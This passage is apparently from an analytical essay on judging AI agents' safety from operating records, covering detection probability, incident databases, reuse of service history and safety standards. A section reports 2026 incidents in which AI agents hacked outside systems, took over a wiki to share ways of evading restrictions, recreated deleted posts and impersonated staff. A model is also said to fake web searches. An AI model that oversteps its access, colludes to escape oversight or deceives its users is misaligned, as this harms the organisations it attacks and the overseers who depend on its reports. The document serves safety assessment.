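Failure rates and damage rates can give very different impressions of the same two activities. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the national death rate for human drivers is about one death per 3.7 million hours, which is about 270 times the limit for catastrophic failures of airliners. If a catastrophic failure kills 150 people, the airliner limit in deaths per vehicle hour is a little over half the rate for cars. Each passenger is still far safer in the airliner, because those deaths are spread over 150 people.

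Even Waymo's mileage is modest by the standard for electronic safety systems. At 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. If the taxis had driven that far without a dangerous failure, the rule of three would support the second-lowest of the standard's four grades, which allows one such failure per million hours. The next grade would require 30 million hours without one. The comparison is rough because the standard applies to equipment failures, and other drivers caused many of Waymo's crashes.

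Counting incidents can't help estimate the rate of a harm that could happen only once. MIRI recalls that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, decided to leave if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above 3 in 1,000,000. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These figures are opinions, not measurements, and MIRI acknowledges that its essay compares the total risk from a whole field with annual limits for single plants. Still, a clean record can't reassure anyone about extinction, because anyone alive to check the record will find that extinction hasn't happened.

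The right limit for the office agent depends on how much harm a serious incident does. Suppose the agent completes a million tasks a year. At the owner's limit of one serious incident per 10 million tasks, it would cause one every ten years. If each incident costs $200,000, the expected loss is $20,000 a year, which many companies would accept. If each incident kills someone, the risk is a thousand times what a well-run refinery accepts from a single hazard. To match the refinery, the agent could cause at most one death per 10 billion tasks. An owner with no other evidence would need 30 billion clean tasks to show that it meets this limit, which would take 30,000 years.

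## Whether the incidents would have been recorded

Premise 2 of the manager's argument is that somebody would have recorded a serious incident if one had happened. Every bound so far depends on this assumption, which is a large one for the office agent because its owner may never hear about a misdirected payment.

### From an incident to an entry in the record

An incident reaches the record only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the AI system, judges it to be reportable and then reports it. Suppose people notice 80% of the office agent's serious incidents. They trace 60% of those to the agent and blame the rest on a clerk or the bank. They judge 70% of the traced incidents serious enough to report, and they actually report 60% of those. The *detection probability*, d, is the product:

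d = 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.2

Each percentage applies only to the incidents that passed the previous stage, so multiplying them is valid even if the stages influence one another. In this example, four in five incidents go unrecorded, even though the loss at any single stage doesn't look alarming.

If a task causes a serious incident with probability p, it adds an entry to the record with probability d × p. The chance of a clean record after n tasks is then (1 − dp)^n, and setting this to 5% gives

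p ≈ 3/(d × n)

With perfect recording, the office agent's upper confidence bound is 3 serious incidents per million tasks. If only one incident in five is recorded, the bound is 15 per million, and the owner needs 150 million clean tasks instead of 30 million to show that the agent meets its limit. At that recording rate, an agent that had caused three serious incidents would still have a clean record about half the time. If only one incident in a hundred is recorded, the bound is 300 per million.

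Owners rarely know d, the probability that an incident is recorded, and using an average guess makes the upper bound on the incident rate too low. Suppose an owner thinks d is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Using the average, 0.5, gives a bound of 6 per million. But a clean record is much more likely when recording is poor, and allowing for this raises the bound to about 23 per million. An owner who is unsure of d should therefore use a value near the bottom of the plausible range.

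A record can also be suspiciously clean. If it shows a million tasks without even a small error, the agent could be exceptionally good, but a broken log would explain the record equally well.

Some kinds of harm are more likely to be detected than others. A missing $50 million is hard to overlook, whereas an agent could send one customer's data to another for years before anyone noticed. Some agents also hide what they do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It has 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of those involve both overreach and deception. The list includes only cases that people uncovered, so it would omit any agent that hid its actions successfully.

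### Counts without a denominator

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite the Stanford AI Index, which counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of very serious events. It is tempting to treat such a series as a measure of danger, but the count depends on three quantities:

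recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × detection probability

The number of recorded incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. The failure rate would still have fallen by about 22% if people used AI twice as much and reported the same share of incidents, or if use stayed the same and each incident became twice as likely to be recorded. Without separate figures for use and for the share of incidents recorded, nobody can tell whether AI systems became safer or more dangerous.

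In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (April 2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues tested how much a reader can learn from the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection based on media reports. They borrowed methods from public-health agencies, which also work with late and incomplete case reports. They adjusted the counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention, then sorted each month into a phase, such as "rapid expansion". They define the earliest phase, "no evidenced occurrence", as a lack of evidence that incidents occurred, not as evidence that none did.

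Driverless cars allow an unusual check on this approach because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Between July 2014 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded 75 driverless-car incidents, and 57% of the months had none. From January 2019 onwards, California received between 1 and 22 collision reports every month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their phases agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

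A month without entries in the database was therefore almost no evidence that no collisions had happened. The comparison is harsh on the database, since California counts minor scrapes and journalists mostly cover crashes that hurt someone or make a good story. It doesn't show that the database missed deaths or serious injuries.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the growth in the number of driverless cars, roughly a hundredfold over the period, affected the incident counts more than any change in the safety of each car. For the four years with mileage data, the monthly count was flat while incidents per million miles fell. That fall is small enough to be due to chance, and for the earlier years the conclusion relies on the assumption that companies rarely make their cars less safe. Still, they needed the mileage data to separate growth in the number of cars from changes in risk.

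They also found that driverless-car incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened. A similar delay would weaken the office agent's record too. Suppose the agent spread its million tasks evenly over the past year, and every serious incident was reported, but exactly 170 days late. Only incidents from about the first 530,000 tasks would be in the record by now, so the bound would be 5.6 per million.

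### How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI agents attacked or misused other people's computer systems in a series of incidents, many of which happened while developers or researchers were testing the agents. These cases show the points at which an incident can go unrecorded, though they can't provide a failure rate for agents doing office work.

| Event | Happened | Discovered | Made public |
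|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hacks external systems | January | August, by Anthropic | September |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Spring | June, by a moderator of the wiki | September, by outside researchers |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | Second week of July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role five days later |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | Before Anthropic's July review | July, by Anthropic | 30 July |
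| Trajectory Labs' agents attack Epoch AI's website | 20 October | The same day, by Epoch AI | By 16 November |

A clean record can be misleading when nobody has looked for incidents, as Anthropic's case shows. After the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. According to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), the review found six runs, across three separate incidents, in which models had compromised real organisations. Before the review, with no incidents recorded, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 21 such runs per million. The six runs amount to 43 per million, about twice that bound. Counting the three incidents instead gives a rate equal to the bound.

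Even the review was incomplete. According to *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, Anthropic had overlooked a set of test sessions and found the January incident when it examined them in August.

The German wiki was a 25-year-old site that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to post anyway, and used the wiki to share answers and methods for evading their restrictions. The outside researchers counted about 18,000 posts, according to their page on collusion.wiki, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. SiliconANGLE reports that when a moderator started deleting the posts in June, the agents created backup pages. The researchers could reconstruct most of the exchange only because the wiki's software happens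 to save every edit longer than 64 characters.

Tracing an event to the right system can be difficult even for the company that runs it. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent had entered its systems but not which model it was or who operated it. ElcomSoft, a security company, notes that OpenAI identified both five days later. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had taken a week to realise that the attackers were its own agents. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May. OpenAI had the agents' logs, which a company supplying an office agent's customer would not have.

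An incident may never count against any developer's record if nobody can establish who was responsible. The research company Transluce reported that agents had tried and failed to break into one Canadian and one American government website. The methods resembled earlier ones attributed to OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently link these attempts to OpenAI (444.hu, *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni*, 2026).

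Even an incident that people have noticed and traced can fall below the threshold for reporting. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, uses this case to argue that reporting rules have serious gaps. Anyone who relied only on California's mandatory reports would have missed the breach. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, so the same company could have a clean record in one jurisdiction and not in another.

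The number of incidents also depends on what is treated as one incident. The UK's AI Security Institute found that agents had gone beyond the limits of its tests in 10 of 122 runs. It identified 19 unauthorised actions, but most came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent in late July. A reader could reasonably record these findings as 19 incidents, 10, or only a few.

Finally, companies may be unwilling to report incidents. OpenAI officials knew about the wiki for weeks but kept it quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach, according to a Reuters report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Irregular, a company that ran tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta attacked real systems, published a post-mortem. But The Record notes that it examines only one of Anthropic's incidents, and The Blaze notes that it gives no total.

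Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, was more open. Trajectory Labs, a research company, had told about 40 agents to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. On 20 October, the agents began searching Epoch's real website for administrators' passwords and confidential test logs. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy, as well as a hotline where the agents could write to its staff. Within three hours, the decoy had received 36,411 requests and the hotline 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs found the attack in the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

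Both organisations then published their material, as AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes, so the public learned of the attack within four weeks. Epoch published its account voluntarily but needed Trajectory Labs to identify the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The quick disclosure depended on the attacker keeping transcripts, reading them and admitting the attack, which the office agent's owner can't expect a fraudster to do.

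Discoveries also cluster, because finding one incident makes people look for others. Anthropic began its review because of the Hugging Face breach. Willison (2026) notes that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites for activity by OpenAI's agents and found some. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists a gym booking website and an Australian government healthcare site among the targets that became known in the months after the breach.

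Databases can make a cluster of discoveries look like a cluster of incidents by dating incidents later than they happened. The AI Incident Database dates Anthropic's breaches to 30 July, the day they were disclosed. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) is dated 6 September, although the takeover happened in spring. A chart of such entries would make it look as if agents suddenly became dangerous in the summer of 2026. Part of the increase came from people starting to look for incidents, and the months before it were less safe than they seemed at the time.

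### Logs that leave out the type of failure

A recorded incident can still mislead an assessor if the entry lacks detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that public databases rarely include an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, because reporting is voluntary and developers may consider this material sensitive. Without that reasoning, it is harder to find out why an incident happened.

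Leaving out the type of failure can also distort the statistics. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) analyzes a safety monitor in a driverless car. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Before it operates, an assessor is 90% confident that it makes at most about one error in ten billion decisions. The assessor then uses conservative Bayesian inference to update this confidence based on the operating record.

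Whether the log distinguishes the two types of failure makes no difference while the record is clean, but it makes a large difference after a single failure. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who knows the type of error needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain the original level of confidence. If the log records only that a failure occurred, an assessor using the same method needs about a thousandth as many.

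Suppose the office agent's log records one failure but not its type, so the agent may have held up a genuine invoice or paid a forged one. If the assessor learns that it paid a forgery, the least favourable prior includes the possibility that acceptable agents almost never do so, which makes this one payment strong evidence against the agent. If the assessor can't rule out that an acceptable agent *never* pays a forgery, no amount of clean operation afterwards will restore confidence. An assessor who knows only that something went wrong can't treat the failure as strong evidence, since even acceptable agents occasionally fail in some way.

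Choosing the most pessimistic prior is therefore not enough to make a conclusion cautious when the log lacks detail. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types consistent with the log and using the lowest confidence. For two unlabelled failures, there are three combinations. The lowest confidence can be zero, so recording each failure's type in the first place is far more useful.

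The calculation accounts for missing labels but not for unrecorded incidents, and it assumes that somebody has judged every decision correctly. Judging can be hard when a safeguard has intervened. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the assessor has to work out whether there would have been a crash without the braking. The office agent's owner faces the same problem with every payment the bank blocks. An owner with a clean record may not discover that its log is too vague until the first incident, when it has to decide whether to restore the tests it cut.

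### Systems and observers that disappear

Companies tend to withdraw systems that cause serious incidents, so the systems still in service look safer than the technology is. Suppose that vendors sell 1,000 agents with a true rate of 10 serious incidents per 10 million tasks, ten times the owner's limit, and withdraw each agent after its first serious incident. After enough time for each agent to complete a million tasks, about 368 are still on sale, all with clean records. A customer who adds up those records gets 368 million clean tasks and an upper bound of 0.08 serious incidents per 10 million tasks, about a twelfth of the limit.

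The customer can correct this by including the withdrawn agents' tasks and incidents, if anyone has kept the records. The same selection has occurred among driverless taxi companies. Abraham and colleagues note that Cruise left the market after an incident in October 2023, so a survey of the fleets now in service would leave out one of the most informative.

An extreme version of this problem is the *anthropic shadow* (unrelated to the company Anthropic). Anyone able to check the historical record will find no human extinction in it, so some philosophers conclude that the record makes the risk look too low. Critics reply that survival is more likely when the risk is low, so having survived is still evidence of low risk, even though nobody could have observed extinction. The dispute matters little for AI so far, because even if the critics are right, five years without a catastrophe would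 rule out only annual risks above about 45%, at 95% confidence.

### Raising the detection probability

The simplest way to raise d is to monitor the system in use. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitored their AI systems in operation. The office agent's owner could check every payment against the bank statement and the supplier's confirmation, which would reveal most misdirected payments within weeks. GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator.

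People also have to feel safe reporting incidents. Wei and Heim describe the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the aviation regulator handed over to NASA. Pilots and others trust NASA with their mistakes because it doesn't regulate airlines and can offer anonymity and some protection from liability. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports that would make its own work look bad. GovAI proposes a trial of similar protections for AI developers that report early and candidly.

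If the owner accepts the manager's proposal and promises to cut testing after a year without a serious incident, everyone who finds the tests a nuisance will have a reason to call the next incident minor.

Reports should also come from many kinds of people. Wei and Heim give the example of pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, hospitals and poison control centres all supply information. For the office agent, the equivalent would be a way for suppliers and banks to report a suspicious payment directly to the owner. Wei and Heim found that some AI developers give even their own users no way to report harm.

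An outside audit can check whether the record is complete if the auditors are allowed to look beyond the known incidents. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Redwood Research, which took part, states that earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation process were outside their scope. The report could therefore explain the Hugging Face attack in detail without establishing how many others there had been. Anthropic has since promised METR wider access, including to transcripts from outside the periods of its known incidents, where any missing incidents would be.

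An owner can also measure d by staging incidents. Suppose an auditor secretly arranges 20 harmless payments that look like serious losses, and all 20 reach the record. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that d is at least 86%, so the office agent's bound rises only from 3 to about 3.5 per million. The estimate holds only if real incidents are as easy to spot as the staged ones.

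*Capture-recapture* estimates how many incidents are missing by comparing two independent sources. Biologists use it to count fish: they catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a new catch has marks. Suppose the office agent's log contains 60 small payment errors. An accountant who hasn't seen the log finds 40 errors, of which 12 are also in the log. The log contains 12 of the accountant's 40, so its detection probability is about 30%. The estimated total is

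60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The log and the accountant's findings together contain 88 different errors, which leaves about 112 that are in neither. This estimate is rough because only 12 errors appear in both, and d could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%. If serious incidents reached the log as rarely as these small errors do, the bound of 3 per million would rise to about 10 per million. That is probably too pessimistic, since people look harder for a $200,000 error than for a $50 one.

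Capture-recapture requires the two sources to be independent. If the log and the accountant both rely on complaints from the same customers, they will find many of the same errors, and the estimated total will be too low. Comparing METR's list of 44 agent incidents with the AI Incident Database would have this weakness, because both consist of events already documented by somebody. The method also can't work on an empty record, because there is nothing to match. An owner with no serious incidents on file has to estimate d from small errors and near misses, then judge whether a serious incident would be easier or harder to detect.

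## Whether past operation speaks for a new version or a new use

Suppose the office agent's vendor replaces its language model, and the owner wants to start selling the agent to hospitals. Premise 4 of the manager's argument, that the future will resemble the past, then needs separate defences for the new model and the new customers. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that two people running the same program can encounter its faults at very different rates. Developers should therefore state which version and which use a reliability claim covers.

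Some software faults cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing 100 of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. But these intervals depend on how people use the program. A fault that caused a failure once in 5,000 years can cause one every week under a new use, even if the code hasn't changed.

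### Four changes that can break the link

A repair, a new tool or retraining may change the system itself. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes the evidence that would suit different changes. If engineers add an independent safeguard that can only block dangerous actions, the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed. If they repair a fault, the system will probably improve, but some repairs introduce new faults, so an assessor should check how often similar repairs have made systems worse.

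Neither argument works for a retrained language model, because retraining can alter its response to any input. The owner would have to give both versions the same tasks and look for those that only the new version gets wrong. If there are none among 3,000 tasks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 1,000 for the share of newly mishandled tasks. That would rule out a general decline, but the bound is still 10,000 times the owner's limit for serious incidents.

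The operational profile may change while the agent stays the same. Its overall failure rate is

sum over all types of task of (share of tasks of that type × failure rate for that type)

Suppose that 900,000 of the million clean tasks were lookups and 100,000 were payments, and that 90% of a new customer's tasks would be payments. The upper confidence bound then rises from 3 serious incidents per million tasks to 27. To apply the old record to the new customer, the owner needs logs that show the mix of tasks in both the old use and the new one, and a reason to think that the new customer's payments are no harder. A record from a harder mix is easier to apply to a new use. Salako and colleagues show that a stress test can support a claim about ordinary use if it contains more of the dangerous types of task and each type is as difficult as it is in ordinary use.

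Giving the agent more autonomy also changes its use. If a clerk had to approve each payment, the record reflects how the agent and the clerk performed together. The best evidence about the agent alone is the list of payments the clerk rejected, if that list exists.

The conditions in which a system operates can change without any decision by its owner. Attackers learn which forgeries work, and a bank may alter its checks. In the earlier example, the agent approved forty forged invoices and the bank blocked every transfer. If the bank had blocked none, the same approvals would have led to forty losses. The owner therefore needs recent evidence, such as the trend in blocked transfers, tests with current fraud methods and confirmation that the safeguards still work. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives similar reasons for developers of automated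 vehicles to keep monitoring and revising the safety argument after release.

Finally, the scale may change. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the owner's limit causes, on average, one serious incident every ten years at a million tasks a year, and one every year at ten million. Its failure rate per task may also rise, because a fraudster who finds a forgery that fools one copy can send it to every customer on the same day. If small errors and near misses per task stayed level while the number of copies grew tenfold, that is some evidence that growing further is safe. It is little evidence about the risk of many copies failing at once, and a cap on total payments per day would be more reassuring there.

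### Resetting the record or inheriting it

One extreme position is that any change resets the record to zero. Les Chambers, who took this position in the mailing-list thread with Strigini, cites the July 2019 outage in which one bad firewall rule at the internet company Cloudflare took down a large part of the web. The example shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to the size of its effect. But if the office agent's vendor updates it every week, a strict reset would never leave the agent with more than a week's record, however many years it runs.

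Salako and colleagues consider this too severe. They accept that a small change can ruin a system's reliability, but they think this rarely happens, so the old record is still relevant evidence, only somewhat weaker. It is hard to say how much weaker.

A developer may cite the record of a similar system as evidence that a new one is safe. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls working on such a claim for the US nuclear regulator. A company wanted to use its software in new reactors on the grounds that the software had run for four or five decades without a failure.

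Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, uses an invented temperature sensor to show how such a claim can go wrong. A hundred of these sensors have run for a year, more than half a million hours, without a dangerous failure. The manufacturer then has to switch to a new supporting chip, and sells the sensor to a plant that reaches extreme heat for a few hours every day. The old plants reached such temperatures only in emergencies.

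The new chip reports more errors in extreme heat, and the sensor's log is too small to hold them. In the old plants, an emergency always ended in a shutdown, which restarted the software before the log could overflow. In the new plant, the sensor fails about every two weeks, although its safety grade allows only one dangerous failure in about ten years. Every part works within its specification, and an assessor had judged the two uses "sufficiently similar".

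### The "proven in use" provisions

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, allows manufacturers to rely on service history under certain conditions. Salako and colleagues say the record must concern an identical system under identical conditions of use, but Ladkin complains that the software part of the 2010 edition requires only sufficiently similar use. The automation company Omron explains that if the earlier conditions differed in any way, the manufacturer needs analysis and testing in addition to the service record.

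The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum evidence for a proven-in-use claim, including a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, recorded hours of use, a history of software revisions and evidence that the application is "clearly comparable". The office agent's owner could probably supply the hours, but the revision history may be harder to get if the vendor runs the language model on its own computers and updates it without notice.

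ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, lets a manufacturer claim credit for a component's past operation if its design and conditions of use are still identical, or very nearly identical. The manufacturer must also assess any later change. For the strictest safety grade, it must show with 70% confidence that relevant incidents happen less than once per billion hours. That requires about 1.2 billion hours without an incident, or 3 billion for 95% confidence.

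Strict conditions can also put careful manufacturers at a disadvantage. In Ladkin's story, the manufacturer repairs the sensor and collects another half-million clean hours. That record is still too short for a customer who needs a higher safety grade, so the manufacturer turns the customer down. The customer buys from a competitor that keeps poorer logs but has met the formal requirements.

### "No worse than the existing system"

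Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, look for a position between the extremes. They assign a probability, c, to the claim that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's, and then apply conservative Bayesian inference. Regulators already use this kind of claim informally. French railway law, for instance, requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as it was before.

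Suppose an assessor knows that the old system fails at a rate of p_A. Before any tests of the new one,

expected failure rate of the new system ≤ 1 − c × (1 − p_A)

Suppose the old system fails once in 1,000 demands. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, the upper bound on its probability of failure per demand is also one in 1,000. If the assessor is only 90% certain, the bound rises to about one in 10, because the worst-case prior assigns the other 10% to the possibility that the new system always fails.

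A few tests can rule out such a hopeless system. In another example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on at most one in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Ten clean tests lower the bound on the new system's failure rate to about 5 in 1,000, and a thousand lower it to 1.04 in 1,000. But no number of clean tests can lower it below one in 1,000, since the new system may be no better than the old one, and the old one may fail on exactly one in 1,000 demands. To go lower, the assessor needs stronger evidence about the old system. If there is a 50% probability that the old system has no faults, 10,000 clean tests lower the bound to about 4 in 100,000.

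The paper also shows that using everything known about the old system as the prior for the new one is not cautious, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is better. In one of the paper's examples, after 100,000 clean tests this prior gives an expected failure rate of about 0.9 per 100,000, while the true worst case is 2.6. Using this prior means assuming that if the old system was bad, the new one is equally bad and would therefore have failed the tests. But the new system might be just good enough to pass them and still be mediocre.

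*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) extends the method to a change of setting. Its example is an unchanged driverless car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The paper counts the car's exposure in scenarios, which are short driving situations.

Before looking at the operating record, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 winter scenarios, and equally confident of the same rate in summer. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The car then completes 200 summer scenarios without a failure. The assessor wants to support the looser claim that it fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios.

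According to the paper, the assessor can be 84.4% confident in that claim without any winter record, and 89.9% confident with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, or roughly eight for each summer scenario.

The percentages appear to be too high. A prior can satisfy all the printed constraints and give only 82.7% and 84.7%, so the guaranteed confidence can't be higher than those figures. The exchange rate is more plausible, since by the same calculation the winter record is worth at most about 160 summer scenarios.

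Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also find that the assessor's beliefs before operation limit how far the winter record can raise confidence in summer driving, however long that record is. Salako and colleagues had earlier studied a similar model, in which a car moves from one city to another. They found that, beyond a certain point, a longer clean record in the first city *increases* the testing needed in the second.

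In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% confident of a very low death rate in each city and 95% confident that the second city is no worse than the first. The aim is to be 95% confident that the second city has at most one death per 100 million miles. An assessor who ignores the first city needs 75.5 million miles without a death in the second. By the paper's formula, an assessor who counts 460 million clean miles in the first city needs only about 17 million in the second. But with 10 billion clean miles in the first city, the number needed in the second rises to about 112 million.

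This happens because the assessor has left open the possibility that the car is almost perfect in the first city and dangerous in the second. The longer the car's record in the first city stays clean, the better that possibility fits the record. An assessor can reduce the problem by showing that even a car that is almost perfect in the first city would probably do no worse in the second.

The seasonal example depends heavily on the 90%. Fewer difficult scenarios make summer safer only if each kind of scenario is as dangerous as in winter and the list of difficult ones is complete. Summer may, for instance, bring more children and cyclists onto the streets. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the car's software to future work, so the office agent's owner can't use their exchange rate to work out how much a million tasks with the old language model count as evidence about the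 new one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as an amended version of the 737, which dates from the 1960s, so Boeing could rely on earlier approvals for many unchanged parts. But the MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which altered its handling when the nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On each of two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

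*Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, found that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system that would activate only in limited conditions, so MCAS didn't receive a more detailed review. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it could activate at low speed and move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found that MCAS had never been evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. The panel recommended that regulators examine how a change affects the whole aircraft.

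On earlier 737s, a false reading from the sensor could produce misleading warnings, but those planes had no MCAS to push the nose down in response. Decades of operation could show how often such sensors failed, but not how much harm a failure would do once MCAS relied on them. Boeing also expected pilots to recognise an MCAS malfunction as a familiar fault and deal with it quickly. In its final report on the first crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were wrong.

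The MAX had a clean record of its own for about seventeen months of airline service before its first crash. After that crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, according to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). The aircraft still kept flying until after the second crash.

Carrying approval over from one version to the next can still be reasonable. Retesting every unchanged part would have taken effort away from testing MCAS. The mistake was to treat a new function as a small extension of an old one, and so to give the least scrutiny to the part with no service history.

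### Two successive AI models

New versions of AI models usually perform better than old ones, but they can be less safe. Suppose the office agent's owner gives the old and the new language model the same simulated task 200 times each, and counts the runs in which a model breaks into a system unrelated to the task without being asked. The old model does so in 10 runs and the new one in 50, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

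These figures don't give a failure rate for office work, because the owner designed the simulated task to include an opportunity to break in. They also count only successful break-ins, so the increase may reflect greater skill as much as greater willingness. If the old model had often tried to break in and failed, its record would have made it look safer than it was.

Such a result would be a reason to make the "no worse" claim separately for each kind of harm. The new model may misread fewer invoices and still be more likely to break into a supplier's system when that would help it finish a task. An owner who is 90% confident that the new model is "no worse", based on fewer invoice errors, has no basis for applying that figure to break-ins.

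### Harm that depends on an opportunity

Some harmful behaviour can occur only when the system meets a particular opportunity, such as a password left in a file or a payment that nobody will check. Its rate is then

frequency of the opportunity × probability that the system takes it

Suppose that one task in 10 million exposes an administrator's password to the office agent, and that the agent misuses such a password 30% of the time. The agent has about a 97% chance of completing a million tasks without misusing a password. In most records of that length, it will never have seen one. The owner then gives the agent to a customer whose staff keep passwords in shared documents, which raises the exposure rate to one task in 1,000. The agent will then misuse about 300 passwords per million tasks.

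The clean record was accurate and the agent hasn't changed, but the record contained no evidence about how the agent behaves when it finds a password. Similarly, Ladkin's sensor had rarely been exposed to prolonged heat, and the 737 MAX flew safely until a sensor gave a particular kind of false reading.

A new version of an AI system can also create opportunities, because opportunities depend partly on skill. A model that can't find a weakness in the bank's software has no opportunity to exploit it, but its successor may find the weakness on the first day in the same surroundings. Giving a system more autonomy has a similar effect. If a clerk must approve each of an agent's payments, the agent never has the opportunity to make an unchecked one, so its behaviour under supervision may be a poor guide to what it will do alone.

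To work out how much evidence the record provides about such behaviour, the owner has to count the opportunities for it instead of the tasks. If the logs show the agent came across 20 passwords and misused none, the upper confidence bound on its probability of misusing one is about 14%. That is weak evidence, but it also applies at the new customer if the passwords there are equally tempting. If the logs show the agent never came across a password, the million clean tasks provide no evidence about what it would do with one.

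## What testing shows that operation does not

Premise 6 of the manager's argument is that the testing to be cut is worth less than it costs. To judge this premise, the owner has to know what a test can reveal that another million ordinary tasks would not.

### Staged conditions and real ones

Testers can create rare situations instead of waiting for them to occur. In the earlier example, the office agent came across an exposed password once in 10 million tasks and misused it 30% of the time. An engineer can leave a password in a copy of the payment system and have the agent encounter it twenty times in an afternoon. At that rate of misuse, the agent would leave the password alone all twenty times with a probability of less than 0.1%. In ordinary work, the agent would need about 200 million tasks to come across an exposed password twenty times.

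Testers can also measure abilities that nobody has misused yet. An agent may be able to forge a convincing letter from a bank, but its log will contain no evidence of this until somebody asks for such a letter. When testers find a flaw in a copy of the payment system, no customer loses money.

Operation is better than testing at producing cases that no tester thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in real ChatGPT conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Real users also spread a request over many messages. Tests with a single prompt may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to an Anthropic paper summarised in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal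 safety evaluations*.

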